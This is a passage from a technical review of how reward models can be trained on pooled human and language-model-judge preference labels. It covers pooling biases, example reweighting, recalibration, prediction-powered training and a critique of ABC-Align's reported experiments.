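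The formula doesn't show which source is right. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the judge's preference probabilities and people's. By that definition, a judge that marked down US hotline numbers for users in other countries would be biased relative to the OpenAI annotators who preferred those numbers.

Human labels can also be a mixture. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may start to reward different responses. If most labellers work under the same strain, collecting more labels wouldn't remove the shift. The paper offers no new data on reward models to support this hypothesis.

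Real labeling errors are rarely spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that wrong preference labels are common whatever their source, and that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement. Simulations that flip labels at random therefore test a mild form of error, which is why *ABC-Align* (2026), a method for correcting judge labels, adds a test with a real judge whose disagreements with people are mostly about style.

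### Strong and weak preferences

A reward model's scores have to rank many responses at once, so how it ranks one pair also depends on how each response does against others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as the source of each label in a pooled dataset. They prove that Bradley–Terry training with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model that can assign any score to any response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the result under similar idealized conditions.

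Borda count ignores the strength of each source's preferences. Suppose the judge supplies 60% of the labels, and the two sources would rate two answers as follows.

| | People (40% of labels) | Judge (60% of labels) | Weighted average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Answer B | 5 | 4 | 4.4 |

If each source always picks the answer it rates higher, 60% of the pairwise labels favour A, so a reward model trained on them ranks A first. Regression on the ratings would rank B first, because people rate A very low while the judge rates the two answers almost equally. If A contains a dangerous error that only people noticed, regression gives the better ranking.

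No method can recover the average rating from pairwise labels of this kind without information about who made them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for comparisons in general, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for as few as two types of labeller. Recording the source of every label takes almost no effort, and a developer who merges the files without doing so may be unable to correct the resulting errors later.

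### When the sources use the scale differently

Ratings preserve the strength of a preference, but they also give more influence to whichever source uses more of the scale. Suppose people rate two answers 4 and 3, and a judge rates the same answers 2 and 5. With equal numbers of labels, the averages are 3 and 4, so the judge's three-point gap outweighs the people's one-point gap and decides the ranking. The larger gap may not reflect a stronger preference, if preference strength can be compared between people and a language model at all. The judge may just use extreme ratings more often.

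A common remedy is to subtract each source's average rating from its ratings and divide by its standard deviation. This is reasonable if both sources rated similar responses. If people rated an early policy's answers and the judge rated a better policy's, this adjustment also removes the real improvement between the two policies.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded preferences and simulates annotators who misjudge the steps of the scale. Its "systematic shift" moves a label one level up or down with equal probability. This tests whether training tolerates imprecise grades. A source that always grades one level too high would be a different problem, because its errors wouldn't cancel.

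Pairwise labels have a scale problem too, since one source can favor the same answer more consistently than the other. Suppose 75% of people prefer answer A, and a judge picks A every time. The judge correctly identifies the more popular answer, but if it supplies 70% of the labels, the pooled probability of preferring A is 0.925. The learned score gap between the answers is then 2.51, instead of the 1.10 that people's labels alone would give. The average loss on new human labels rises from 0.56 to 0.71, slightly worse than the 0.69 from a model that scores every answer the same.

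The pooled model still ranks A first, so its accuracy on this pair hasn't changed. Rescaling the score gaps using held-out human labels, as is done for calibration, can often correct this kind of overconfidence, but not a gap with the wrong sign.

### When the sources label different items

Developers often have people and language-model judges each label the items they handle best. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Bai and colleagues trained their 2022 reward model on harmlessness preferences from a language model and helpfulness preferences from people. This split can be sensible, but it makes differences between the sources hard to separate from differences between the items.

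Suppose people pass 70% of answers on "uses plain language" and a more lenient judge passes 85% of equally plain answers. To save people's time, a developer gives them the short answers and the judge the long ones. The reward model then learns to predict a pass rate 15 percentage points higher for long answers, even though they are no plainer. If the developer had instead given all the answers to each prompt to the same source, the judge's leniency would have cancelled out in comparisons between those answers. Assigning answers to sources at random also prevents the problem, as long as the judge gets the same share of the long answers as of the short ones.

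Pairwise labels avoid this error when the same source compares both answers, because its general leniency cancels out. They don't help if the sources apply different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this problem using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The experiment pooled two criteria rather than human and judge labels, since all the labels came from people. But a judge that interprets a criterion differently from people would create the same kind of conflict.

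The team trained reward models on each half and on both together. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out helpfulness preferences and counted how often it scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

| Training labels | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
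| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model is a compromise, and it still prefers a harmful response a quarter of the time. The team also trained models that output a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response instead of a single score. When people preferred A to B, the loss was

−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

A large standard deviation means that the training labels conflict over responses of that kind. The team summarized the conflict with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the means. This share was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two pooled. A developer could train the same kind of model separately on human labels, judge labels and the pool of both, and treat a similar drop in r² for the pool as a warning that the labels conflict.

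The spread can also make the reward more cautious. In another version, the model assigned probabilities to several possible scores for each response. Using the first percentile of that distribution as the reward instead of the mean cut the share of harmful preferences from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%.

How far one source's errors spread depends on the reward model. *MiCRo* (2025) treats preferences as a mixture of Bradley–Terry models whose proportions vary with the prompt. Under that description, the judge influences the reward for a prompt only through its share of the labels on similar prompts. If people label every medical question and the judge labels everything else, a flexible model can learn people's preferences on medicine and the judge's elsewhere, but a small one may not separate them. If it has a single coefficient for length, the judge's preference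 for long answers carries over to medical questions.

Instead of learning a single pooled score, a reward model can have a separate output layer for each source, as ArmoRM did for helpfulness ratings from people and from GPT-4. But if the backbone is frozen, separate linear layers share no trainable parameters, so the judge labels don't improve the layer that predicts people's labels. *PrefMoE* (2026) trains several output layers on a shared network, with a gating layer that weights their outputs for each input. It was designed for pools of crowdsourced and synthetic preferences, but those preferences compare sequences of actions rather than texts.

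### Tests of pooled training

An early experiment found no benefit from adding judge labels to human ones. In 2023, Lee and colleagues trained a summarization reward model on both human preferences and preferences from PaLM 2 L. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and evaluators showed no clear preference between the two trained policies. The team suggested that using many more judge labels than human labels might work better.

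Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) studied roughly this question in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. Their human labels were 155,577 votes from Arena, a site where users pick the better of two chatbots' responses. Gemini 3 Flash then labelled the same pairs. Its prompt listed qualities such as accuracy, relevance and depth, but the model returned only a winner, so both sources supplied pairwise preferences rather than labels for individual criteria.

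Gemini matched Arena users' votes 68.12% of the time. Those users also disagree with one another, so Gemini wasn't necessarily wrong in the other 32% of cases. The agreement rate can't show whether Gemini's disagreements with users were random or followed a pattern.

The team trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 Gemini labels for other pairs, and on both sets together. They then measured the loss on 547 pairs from Expert, a subset of Arena data with sophisticated, specialized prompts that Arena selected for their difficulty. Arena's users voted on these pairs, so the test favours training labels from the same source.

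When every label counted equally, training on the 45,000 human labels alone gave the lowest loss. Adding 110,000 free-standing Gemini labels, for a total of 155,000, raised the loss, and training on the Gemini labels alone gave the highest.

The result doesn't prove that Gemini's preferences were systematically wrong. Gemini supplied 71% of the pooled labels, so a bias like the one towards long answers could reverse the sign of a score gap. But the loss could also rise if Gemini was just more decisive than people, or if it made random errors. When people prefer an answer with probability 0.90 and the model predicts 0.74, the average loss is 0.41 instead of 0.33, even though the ranking is right. Accuracy on the same pairs would help distinguish these explanations, although a difference of two percentage points would be only about 11 of the 547 pairs.

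### Learning how much each label should count

Driss and colleagues then learned a weight for each training example and repeated the comparison. This time the pooled labels gave the lowest loss of all, and the loss from the Gemini labels alone came much closer to that from the human labels than before.

The method needs a small target set of trusted examples. Here it was 3,000 other pairs from Expert, again with human votes. The reward model trains on the weighted loss

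L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓᵢ is the Bradley–Terry loss on example i and wᵢ is its weight. All weights start at 1. After a stretch of training, the method measures the loss on the target set and calculates how that loss would have changed if each weight had been slightly higher. It raises the weights of examples that helped, lowers those of examples that hurt, and never lets a weight fall below zero.

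The calculation is easiest to see for one training step of size η. Write g for the gradient of the target loss after the step and gᵢ for the gradient of example i's loss before it. A small increase in wᵢ then changes the target loss at the rate

−η g · gᵢ

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on example i also improves the model on the target set, so the example's weight goes up; it goes down if they point in opposite directions. The full method follows these effects through many steps, because an early example also changes what the model learns from later ones. In most runs, the team split each pass through the data into ten segments and updated the example weights after each one, which worked much better than updating them after every step.

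The example with long answers had nine judge labels for every human label. Lowering the weight of all the judge labels equally would restore people's preference only if each counted for less than a ninth of a human label. Weighting labels individually allows a finer correction. The method can keep the three in ten judge labels that agree with most people that the shorter answer is better, while lowering the weight of the other seven.

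Learning 155,000 weights from 3,000 target pairs risks overfitting. In the pooled run, the target and test losses didn't fully track each other, which the team considers a possible sign of this. On the full set of human votes, the first few updates improved the test loss, but later ones improved the fit to the target set while making the test loss worse. The team used a separate set of 100 examples to decide when to stop.

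The weighted runs also had an advantage over the unweighted ones because they used 3,000 human labels of the same kind as the test labels. The fairest comparison is therefore between the weighted pool and the weighted human labels, because both used the same target set. This comparison suggests that Gemini's labels contained useful information that equal weighting wasted. It doesn't show how well a simpler correction, such as one weight for all human labels and another for all of Gemini's, would have worked.

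A developer could also train on the trusted pairs directly. The team tested this with 33,000 Arena votes and a second target, STEM, a set of science, mathematics and coding pairs. Qualified annotators labelled some of the STEM pairs, and the rest were labelled by whether the solution was correct. At every budget, keeping 250 STEM pairs as the target set and adding the others to the training data worked better than either training on all of them or keeping all of them as the target.

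Discarding bad examples is riskier than reducing their weight. On the 155,577 human votes, the team compared its learned weights with three methods that score each example's effect on the target and keep only the best. When TracIn, one of the three, kept 10% of the votes, the shorter response was preferred in 80.6% of them, up from 40.3% in the full set. The loss on STEM was 1.74, far worse than guessing. At their best settings, the three methods kept most of the data, and the lowest loss among them was 0.619, compared with 0.578 for learned weights.

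The target doesn't have to use the same loss as the training data. The team also chose weights to make the reward model's average scores rank chatbots in the same order as Arena's votes. Across nine tests on chatbots held out from training, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 without weights to 0.95. Training directly on the rank correlation had worked poorly in an earlier test. For rubric labels, the target could be a few hundred expert marks on the criteria that matter most, though nobody appears to have tried this.

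### Reusing the weights for larger models

Learning the weights takes a lot of compute for such a small model. With 77,000 human votes and the STEM target, the method needed 58.3 GPU-hours to become competitive with the alternatives on compute and loss. The team therefore tested whether a developer can learn the weights once and reuse them.

The weights were learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model on 45,000 human votes plus 5,000 STEM pairs, then kept fixed while models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained for one pass each. At every size, the weighted model had a lower loss on STEM than the unweighted one.

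Separate weights for each example are useless for new data, so the team also learned a rule that calculates them:

w = log(1 + exp(a · φ + b))

Here φ is a list of 4,608 numbers that a frozen OpenAI embedding model produces to represent the prompt and the two responses. Only the coefficients a and the constant b need training, and the formula keeps every weight positive. On STEM, the rule worked about as well as individual weights. It also improved the three larger models when the team applied it to all 155,577 human votes, most of which it had not been trained on.

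These transfers used human-labelled training data and the STEM target, whereas the mixing result used Expert. The team also transferred weights to a 1.5-billion-parameter model with Expert as the target, separately for human votes and Gemini labels. The paper reports no transfer for the two combined, so it is unknown whether the weighted pool would still beat human labels at 7 billion parameters. The rule might also help less with pooled labels, because it isn't given each label's source. It can reduce a judge's influence only where the texts indicate that a label is likely to be harmful.

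### What the theorem on biased labels assumes

Driss and colleagues also prove that a small set of correct labels can remove a systematic error from a much larger set. The theorem concerns linear regression on numerical labels, not reward models trained on preferences. Each example has two main features and a very large number of weak, irrelevant ones. On average, half the labels in the large set are exactly right. The others are too high or too low by δ, depending on a feature that should have no effect, so more data doesn't average the error out.

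Instead of adjusting weights step by step, the theorem imagines an oracle that tries every subset of a given size, always less than half the data. It fits a model to each subset and chooses the one with the lowest loss on the target set. With at least four correct target labels, the chosen model's expected error falls to zero as the large set grows. The alternative, which trains on the large set and then fine-tunes on the target labels, keeps an expected squared error of at least

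(δ² / 2π) × (λ / (λ + n))²

where n is the number of target labels and λ measures the combined strength of the irrelevant features. If λ is 1, this minimum is 0.0064δ² with 4 target labels but only 0.000016δ² with 100. The guaranteed advantage over fine-tuning is therefore largest when correct labels are very scarce.

No developer could run the oracle, because even 100 examples have about 10²⁹ subsets of size 49, and the paper does not claim that its own method finds the best one. The assumption about correct labels matters more in practice. In the theorem, label correctness is independent of the two features that matter, so the correct half of the labels covers every relevant kind of example. A judge's mistakes can instead be concentrated in one kind of example. If the judge passes every answer that confidently states a wrong dose, all its labels on those answers are wrong, and no subset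 or weighting of its labels can supply a correct one.

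## How can a few human labels correct many judge labels?

A developer can use a small set of human labels to measure how a judge's labels differ from people's, then use that measurement to correct a much larger set of judge labels. Unlike learned example weights, this correction can work even when the judge mislabels every answer of some kind, because people have labeled some of those answers correctly.

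Recalibration replaces each judge label with a prediction of the mark people would have given. Prediction-powered training keeps the judge's labels but removes their average error from each training update. Both methods need some responses labelled by both people and the judge. Neither reduces the need for human labels as much as the low price of judge labels might suggest.

### Recalibrating the judge's marks

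The check set from the section on judges, with its 100 answers on "states the correct dose", can serve as an example.

| | People pass | People fail | Share that people pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 76 | 12 | 86% |
| Judge fails | 4 | 8 | 33% |

To recalibrate, the developer replaces every "pass" from the judge with 0.86 and every "fail" with 0.33, then trains the reward model on these numbers. The usual loss for yes/no marks also works with fractions. The labels for the 100 answers now average 0.80, which matches people's pass rate, whereas the judge's original marks averaged 0.88.

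This map uses only the judge's mark, so it can't separate the 12 wrong answers that the judge passed from the 76 correct ones. It also preserves any bias in how the judge ranks answers. If the judge passes 60% of confidently stated wrong doses and 5% of hesitantly stated ones, their average labels after relabelling are 0.65 and 0.36, so a policy would still get more reward for sounding confident about a wrong dose.

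The developer could fit one map for confident answers and another for hesitant ones. This works if the developer already knows that confidence misleads the judge and has enough human labels for both kinds of answer. The check set has only 20 failures, so splitting them further would make the replacement values very uncertain.

### Predicting what each person would say

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) built a map that uses the judge's answers to several questions at once. The judge, gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, which is now several generations old, answered nine questions about conversations between users and an IT-help chatbot. Eight covered qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality, and the ninth asked how satisfied the user would be overall, on a scale from 1 to 4. The team put each question in a separate prompt and recorded the probability of every allowed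 answer.

A small neural network takes all these probabilities as input and predicts how a particular person would answer each question. Each layer has weights W that apply to everyone and adjustments Wᵃ for person a, and it multiplies its input by W + Wᵃ. If one person hardly ever gives a 4, that person's adjustments can lower the predicted chance of a 4 without affecting anyone else's predictions. The network first trains on all nine questions, then on overall satisfaction alone.

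The training data came from 24 professional annotators, who rated 250 synthetic conversations, with three annotators per conversation. After quality checks, 741 sets of ratings remained. The network predicted overall satisfaction with a root-mean-square error below 0.5, about half the error of the uncorrected judge. When the team recalibrated only the judge's answer about overall satisfaction, the predictions improved but remained poor. The answers to the other eight questions evidently contained a lot of information about satisfaction that the overall rating lacked.

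To relabel a large set of responses, a developer could average the network's predictions of all 24 people's ratings for each response, then train a small reward model on those averages. Hashemi and colleagues suggest using such scores to train text generators, but they tested the network only as an evaluator.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tries to match judges to human scoring without changing the language model. Its method fixes the interpretation of each criterion in advance, links judgments to evidence in the text, and then adjusts the scores to human scoring conventions. Agreement with human scores rose in most tests on four benchmarks, but not for every dataset and model. *Autorubric* offers few-shot calibration, which usually means adding a few human-marked examples to the judge's prompt. This is easy to try, but the developer still has to check whether the examples changed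 the judge's marks on new responses.

### Correcting an average

Correcting an average is easier than correcting individual labels. The judge in the dose example passes 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. Suppose it passes 91% of a later policy's answers and still makes errors at the same rates. The share of correct answers is then about

(0.91 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 89%

The calculation doesn't show which answers are wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more elaborate estimator from the same two error rates, which can differ between groups of outputs. The estimator is for evaluating models, not training them.

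Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also corrects an average. Suppose the 100 answers in the check set are a random sample from a larger collection. People passed 80% of them and the judge passed 88%. The judge also marked 10,000 other answers from the collection and passed 84%. The estimated pass rate for the whole collection is

80% + λ(84% − 88%)

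With λ = 1, this gives 76%. The estimate is below the 80% from people's labels because the judge's marks suggest that the 100 answers happened to be slightly better than the rest. The judge's leniency raises both of its pass rates, so it cancels out. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only people's labels.

Training can use the same correction because the loss, and the gradient that determines each update, are averages over examples.

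### Prediction-powered training step by step

People first label a random sample of the responses. The judge then labels the rest, and also labels the sample without seeing people's labels. The reward model trains on the loss

L(θ) = L(human, small) + λ [L(judge, large) − L(judge, small)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters. L(human, small) is the average loss on the human labels. The other two terms are the average losses on the judge's labels for the large set and for the sample.

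At each training step, the computer draws a batch of responses from each set and calculates three gradients. One comes from the human labels, one from the judge's labels on the same responses, and one from the judge's labels on the large batch. The update follows

g = g(human, small) + λ [g(judge, large) − g(judge, small)]

Both batches are random samples of the same kind of response, so the judge's gradient has the same expected value on each. The bracketed term is therefore zero on average, no matter how biased the judge is, and g is an unbiased estimate of the gradient we would get if people labeled every response. This holds for any λ chosen without looking at the current batch.

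In the earlier example where pooling reversed people's preference, people preferred the longer answer with probability 0.3 and the judge preferred it with probability 0.7. The correction gives 0.3 + λ(0.7 − 0.7) = 0.3 on average, so the reward model learns the same score gap, −0.85, as it would from people's labels.

The guarantee that the correction is unbiased depends on people labelling a random sample. If they label only difficult responses, the judge's average error on those may not match its error on the rest. Even with a random sample, the correction is unbiased only relative to those people's labels. If they all overlook the same dangerous dose, the correction trains the reward model to make the same mistake.

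With λ = 1, the Bradley–Terry loss has another property that matters for small samples. For one pair with score gap d, and a label t that is 1 if the first answer wins and 0 otherwise, the loss equals log(1 + eᵈ) − t d. Subtracting the loss on the judge's label from the loss on the person's leaves

(t(judge) − t(human)) d

This is zero when the person and the judge agree. When they disagree, it keeps falling as the score gap moves towards the person's choice, with no lower limit. The large judge-labelled set restrains the scores, but a model that can memorize the human sample may still give extreme scores to the few disputed pairs. Stopping training when the loss on held-out human labels starts to rise helps prevent this.

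### Why more judge labels stop helping

An unbiased estimate can still be far off if it is noisy, and most of the noise comes from the small human sample. The 80% pass rate estimated from human labels alone on 100 answers has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. With unlimited judge labels and λ = 1, the standard error falls only to 3.9 points. The best λ in this example, 0.53, lowers it to 3.6 points. The developer would get the same precision from about 123 human labels without the judge.

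The limiting factor is the correlation ρ between people's marks and the judge's. With unlimited judge labels and the best λ, the variance of the estimated pass rate is

σ²(1 − ρ²) / n

where σ² is the variance of one human mark and n is the number of human labels. The judge agrees with people on 84% of the answers, but ρ is only 0.43 because both pass most answers and the judge finds few of the failures. The variance therefore falls by about 19%. More judge labels can't reduce it further, but more human labels can.

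Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better than this under fairly general conditions. They consider yes/no scores, random sampling and a judge whose errors the method doesn't try to explain from the content of the prompts. The judge's labels can then multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

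They also prove that this factor is at most 2 when the judge's rate of agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy. Suppose a policy fails a criterion on 10% of its answers and the judge mislabels 10% of all answers. The judge then makes as many errors as there are failures, so its labels are a poor guide to which answers fail.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any benefit. If people and a judge each pass 90% of answers and agree only as often as chance predicts, they will agree on 82% of answers, but the correlation between their labels will be zero and the judge's labels will be useless for this purpose.

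Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' responses. With models from 2024 and earlier, the gain from yes/no judge labels stayed below a factor of 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Earlier studies that they cite rarely found a gain above 50%. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts consistently increased the gain on MMLU, but not to a factor of 2 when the evaluated model was about as good as the judge or better.

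The cap is higher when marking an answer is much easier than writing one. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the policy, the cap rises from 2 to 8. Factual criteria may therefore benefit most when the rubric includes the answer. The cap is a best case, and the actual factor can be much lower. The dose judge makes 16 errors and the policy fails 20 times, so the cap is 2.5, but the actual factor is 1.23.

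These theorems concern the estimate of one average score, not the accuracy of a reward model. The same problem appears in training as noise in the gradient. *ABC-Align* shows that the variance of any prediction-powered gradient of the form above is at least S/n. Here n is the number of human-labelled examples in the batch, and S is the part of the variation in the human gradients that the judge's gradients can't predict:

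S = σ² − C² / σ_f²

In this formula, σ² is the variance of the gradient from one human label, σ_f² is the variance of the gradient from one judge label, and C is the covariance between the two gradients on the same response. Judge labels can help a lot if S is small, but making the large set larger doesn't change S.

### The cost of estimating λ

The calculations above assume that the developer knows the best λ. In practice, the developer estimates it from the human sample, and a bad estimate can make the correction worse than ignoring the judge. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate when this happens for PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference that chooses λ from the data.

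A simple approach uses all the human labels both to choose λ and to compute the estimate. Cross-fitting chooses λ on one half of the human labels and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. The table gives the correlation between human and judge labels that each approach needs to beat human labels alone, assuming that both kinds of label follow a normal distribution and judge labels are unlimited. The last column shows how much useless judge labels increase the variance with cross-fitting, which is the same for any distribution.

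| Human labels (n) | Correlation needed, simple | Correlation needed, cross-fitting | Extra variance from useless judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 4% |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1% |

The formulas for the three columns are 1/√(n − 2), 1/√(n/2 − 2) and 2/(n − 2). With a few hundred human labels the risk is small, so a developer who expects the judge to be moderately informative has little reason to avoid the correction. With 10 or 20 labels, estimating λ can add more error than the judge's labels remove.

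Real data may need more true labels than calculations assuming a normal distribution suggest. In an experiment by Mani and colleagues on protein data, the proxy labels had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ones. The formula for cross-fitting implies an improvement from 8 true labels onwards, but the improvement appeared only at about 20. The simple approach had lower error than cross-fitting in these tests, but its confidence intervals were too narrow. With 20 true labels, they contained the true value only 87% of the time.

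These results also concern averages. Mani and colleagues argue that the same trade-off applies to the estimated gradient in training, but note that it is harder to work out exactly how gradient noise affects the final parameters.

### Trading bias for less noise

ABC-Align departs from the methods above by allowing some of the judge's bias to remain. Its update is

g = (1 − a − b) g(judge, small) + a g(human, small) + b g(judge, large)

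Setting a = 1 gives the prediction-powered gradient, with b acting as λ. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 uses only the judge's labels on the large set. Between these settings, a controls how much of the judge's bias the update removes, and b affects only the noise.

Let B be the distance between the average gradient that the judge's labels give and the one that people's labels give. The remaining bias is (1 − a)B. With the best b and a very large judge-labelled batch, the expected squared error of the gradient is

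(1 − a)² B² + a² S/n

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the noise from the human labels. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best value:

a* = B² / (B² + S/n)

So a* rises when the judge is more biased or there are more human labels. The table gives values for S = 1 and n = 50, so S/n = 0.02.

| B² | a* | Error with a* | Error with full correction (a = 1) | Error with judge labels only |
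|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.0018 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.180 |

The mixture improves most on full correction in the first row, but the judge's labels alone do almost as well there. The mixture's error is always at least half that of the better simple option, and it is exactly half only when B² equals S/n, as in the second row.

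Choosing *a* is also hardest in this case, because the noise in the human labels is as large as the bias the developer is trying to measure. Mani and colleagues cite earlier work which found that methods for combining biased and unbiased estimates do poorly when the bias is about this size. ABC-Align avoids the limits on unbiased correction, but the developer still has to learn about the judge from a few human labels.

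The developer doesn't know B or S, so ABC-Align adjusts a and b during training. Noise makes a gradient longer on average, so the method favours values that keep the combined gradient short. The judge's bias can also shorten the gradient by cancelling part of the true one, so the method subtracts an estimate of this effect. To estimate the effect, it splits the human-labelled batch in half and combines the human gradient from one half with the difference between the human and judge gradients from the other. The halves contain different examples, so their noise is independent and averages out.

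The paper proves that, over many steps, the chosen values of a and b do nearly as well as the best fixed pair. The experiments also smooth the estimate from the two halves over time, which weakens that guarantee.

Minimizing the error of each step may leave in more of the judge's bias than is best for the finished model. In the formula, n counts the human labels in one batch, which was 16 in the reward-model experiments. If S = 1 and B² = 0.02, a* is 0.24 for a batch of 16 human labels but 0.94 for 780 used all at once. Noise from different batches partly cancels over many steps, especially if the steps get smaller, but bias in the same direction accumulates. An appendix to *ABC-Align* proposes a variant that tracks the remaining bias and gradually removes it.

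### What ABC-Align achieved

The most controlled test used artificial data whose true reward was a known weighted sum of 20 features. The reward model learned from 50 noisy labels based on that reward and 5,000 labels from a teacher, the paper's term for whatever supplies the cheap labels. The teacher used slightly wrong weights. Over 25 repetitions, ABC-Align did about as well as training on the teacher's labels alone when the teacher was accurate, and its accuracy fell gradually as the teacher's bias grew.

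Even the most biased teacher in this test would rank roughly 93% of pairs correctly. Its weights differed from the true ones by a vector of length 1, while the true weights typically had a length of about 4.5. The test therefore doesn't cover badly misleading judges.

The main experiment trained reward models on pairwise preferences from Skywork Reward Preference 80K, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as a frozen backbone. The team treated 1%, 5% or 10% of the dataset's labels as trusted human labels. For the other pairs, it created teacher labels by flipping the dataset's labels at random 5%, 10% or 20% of the time.

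With 1% trusted labels and 20% flips, ABC-Align reached 0.77 accuracy on 2,000 held-out pairs. PP-SSL, a prediction-powered method that adjusts λ during training, came second with 0.70, and training on the trusted labels alone reached 0.64. ABC-Align came first in every other combination of trusted labels and flips. With 5% trusted labels and 10% flips, it scored 69.2% on RewardBench, compared with 67.0% for PP-SSL.

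The weak result for pooling is surprising because random flips don't reverse score gaps. By the earlier calculation, a developer needs about six times as many labels when 20% are flipped. The roughly 77,000 noisy labels should then be worth about 13,000 clean ones, far more than the 780 or so trusted labels. Pooling everything should have come close to the best possible result, but it scored no higher than 0.70. One possible explanation is that the training settings suited ABC-Align better than the other methods. Training once on only the noisy labels and once on all 78,000 original labels would help test this, but the paper reports neither run for the Skywork data.

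Two of the paper's results are also hard to reconcile. ABC-Align reached only about 0.68 in a separate comparison with 5% trusted labels and 10% flips, which should be an easier setting than the one that gave 0.77. Sampling error from 2,000 test pairs is about two points either way, too small to explain the nine-point difference. The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs for the reward-model experiments, so the variation between runs is unknown.

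### Biased teachers

The team also replaced the random flips with labels from four small reward models, which don't write a verdict as language-model judges do. According to *ABC-Align*, the Llama teacher's disagreements with the trusted labels were concentrated on features such as length and formatting. All runs used 5% trusted labels, or about 3,900. "Agreement" is the share of held-out pairs for which the teacher's choice matched the dataset's label.

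| Teacher | Agreement | Trusted labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Randomly initialized output layer | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

ABC-Align scored highest with every teacher, and pooling became harmful as the teachers got worse. This is better evidence than the random flips.

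But the best teacher agreed with 82% of the held-out labels, more than any reward model trained with its help. A developer who had that teacher could use it as the reward model instead of the experiment's 3-billion-parameter model, which is larger. Better teachers also didn't always produce better reward models, since the teacher with 74% agreement produced a better one than the teacher with 82%. Correlated errors could explain this, but so could chance differences between runs.

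The strangest result is in the last row. A teacher with a randomly initialized output layer agrees with the trusted labels half the time, no better than chance, yet adding its labels raised accuracy from 0.66 to 0.71. If the method could detect useless labels, it would set both a and b so that the teacher's labels had no effect, and accuracy would stay near 0.66.

There are several possible explanations:

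- The extra responses may help even if their labels don't. A gradient depends on the response and the model's current score as well as the label, so comparing the two batches can reduce some of the noise from an unrepresentative human sample. But PP-SSL also makes this comparison, and it stayed at 0.66.
- ABC-Align gives the human gradient less weight. This may prevent the model from overfitting the 3,900 trusted labels, much as smaller training steps or earlier stopping would. Training on the trusted labels alone might then do equally well with better settings.
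- The run may have been lucky. Five points is more than the choice of test pairs would usually produce, but different random starts and batch orders could add to the variation.

A developer can test for this by running the method several times with coin tosses in place of the judge's labels. If accuracy still rises, that gain doesn't come from the judge's knowledge. Comparing the real judge with this control would give a fairer measure of what the judge's labels add.

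### Who supplied the "human" labels?

*ABC-Align* describes the trusted Skywork labels as human preferences, but the Skywork dataset combines several public sources, some of which contain preferences generated by language models or reward models. So at least some of the trusted labels were probably not human. The random flips started from the same labels, so a mistake in the original dataset would count as correct throughout the experiment.

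The same problem affects the paper's test of direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trusted labels in that test came from a version of UltraFeedback, whose scores came from GPT-4. In a third experiment, on mathematics, the trusted reward came from checking the answers automatically.

These experiments can still show whether a small set of trusted labels corrects a larger, worse set. They are weaker evidence about human labels, which may be less consistent than a language model's. Inconsistency increases σ² and therefore usually S, so a developer would need more human labels. In a convincing test for rubric rewards, qualified people would mark a random sample on each criterion, and a separate set of human marks would be used to compare correction with pooling.

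### Dividing the human labels

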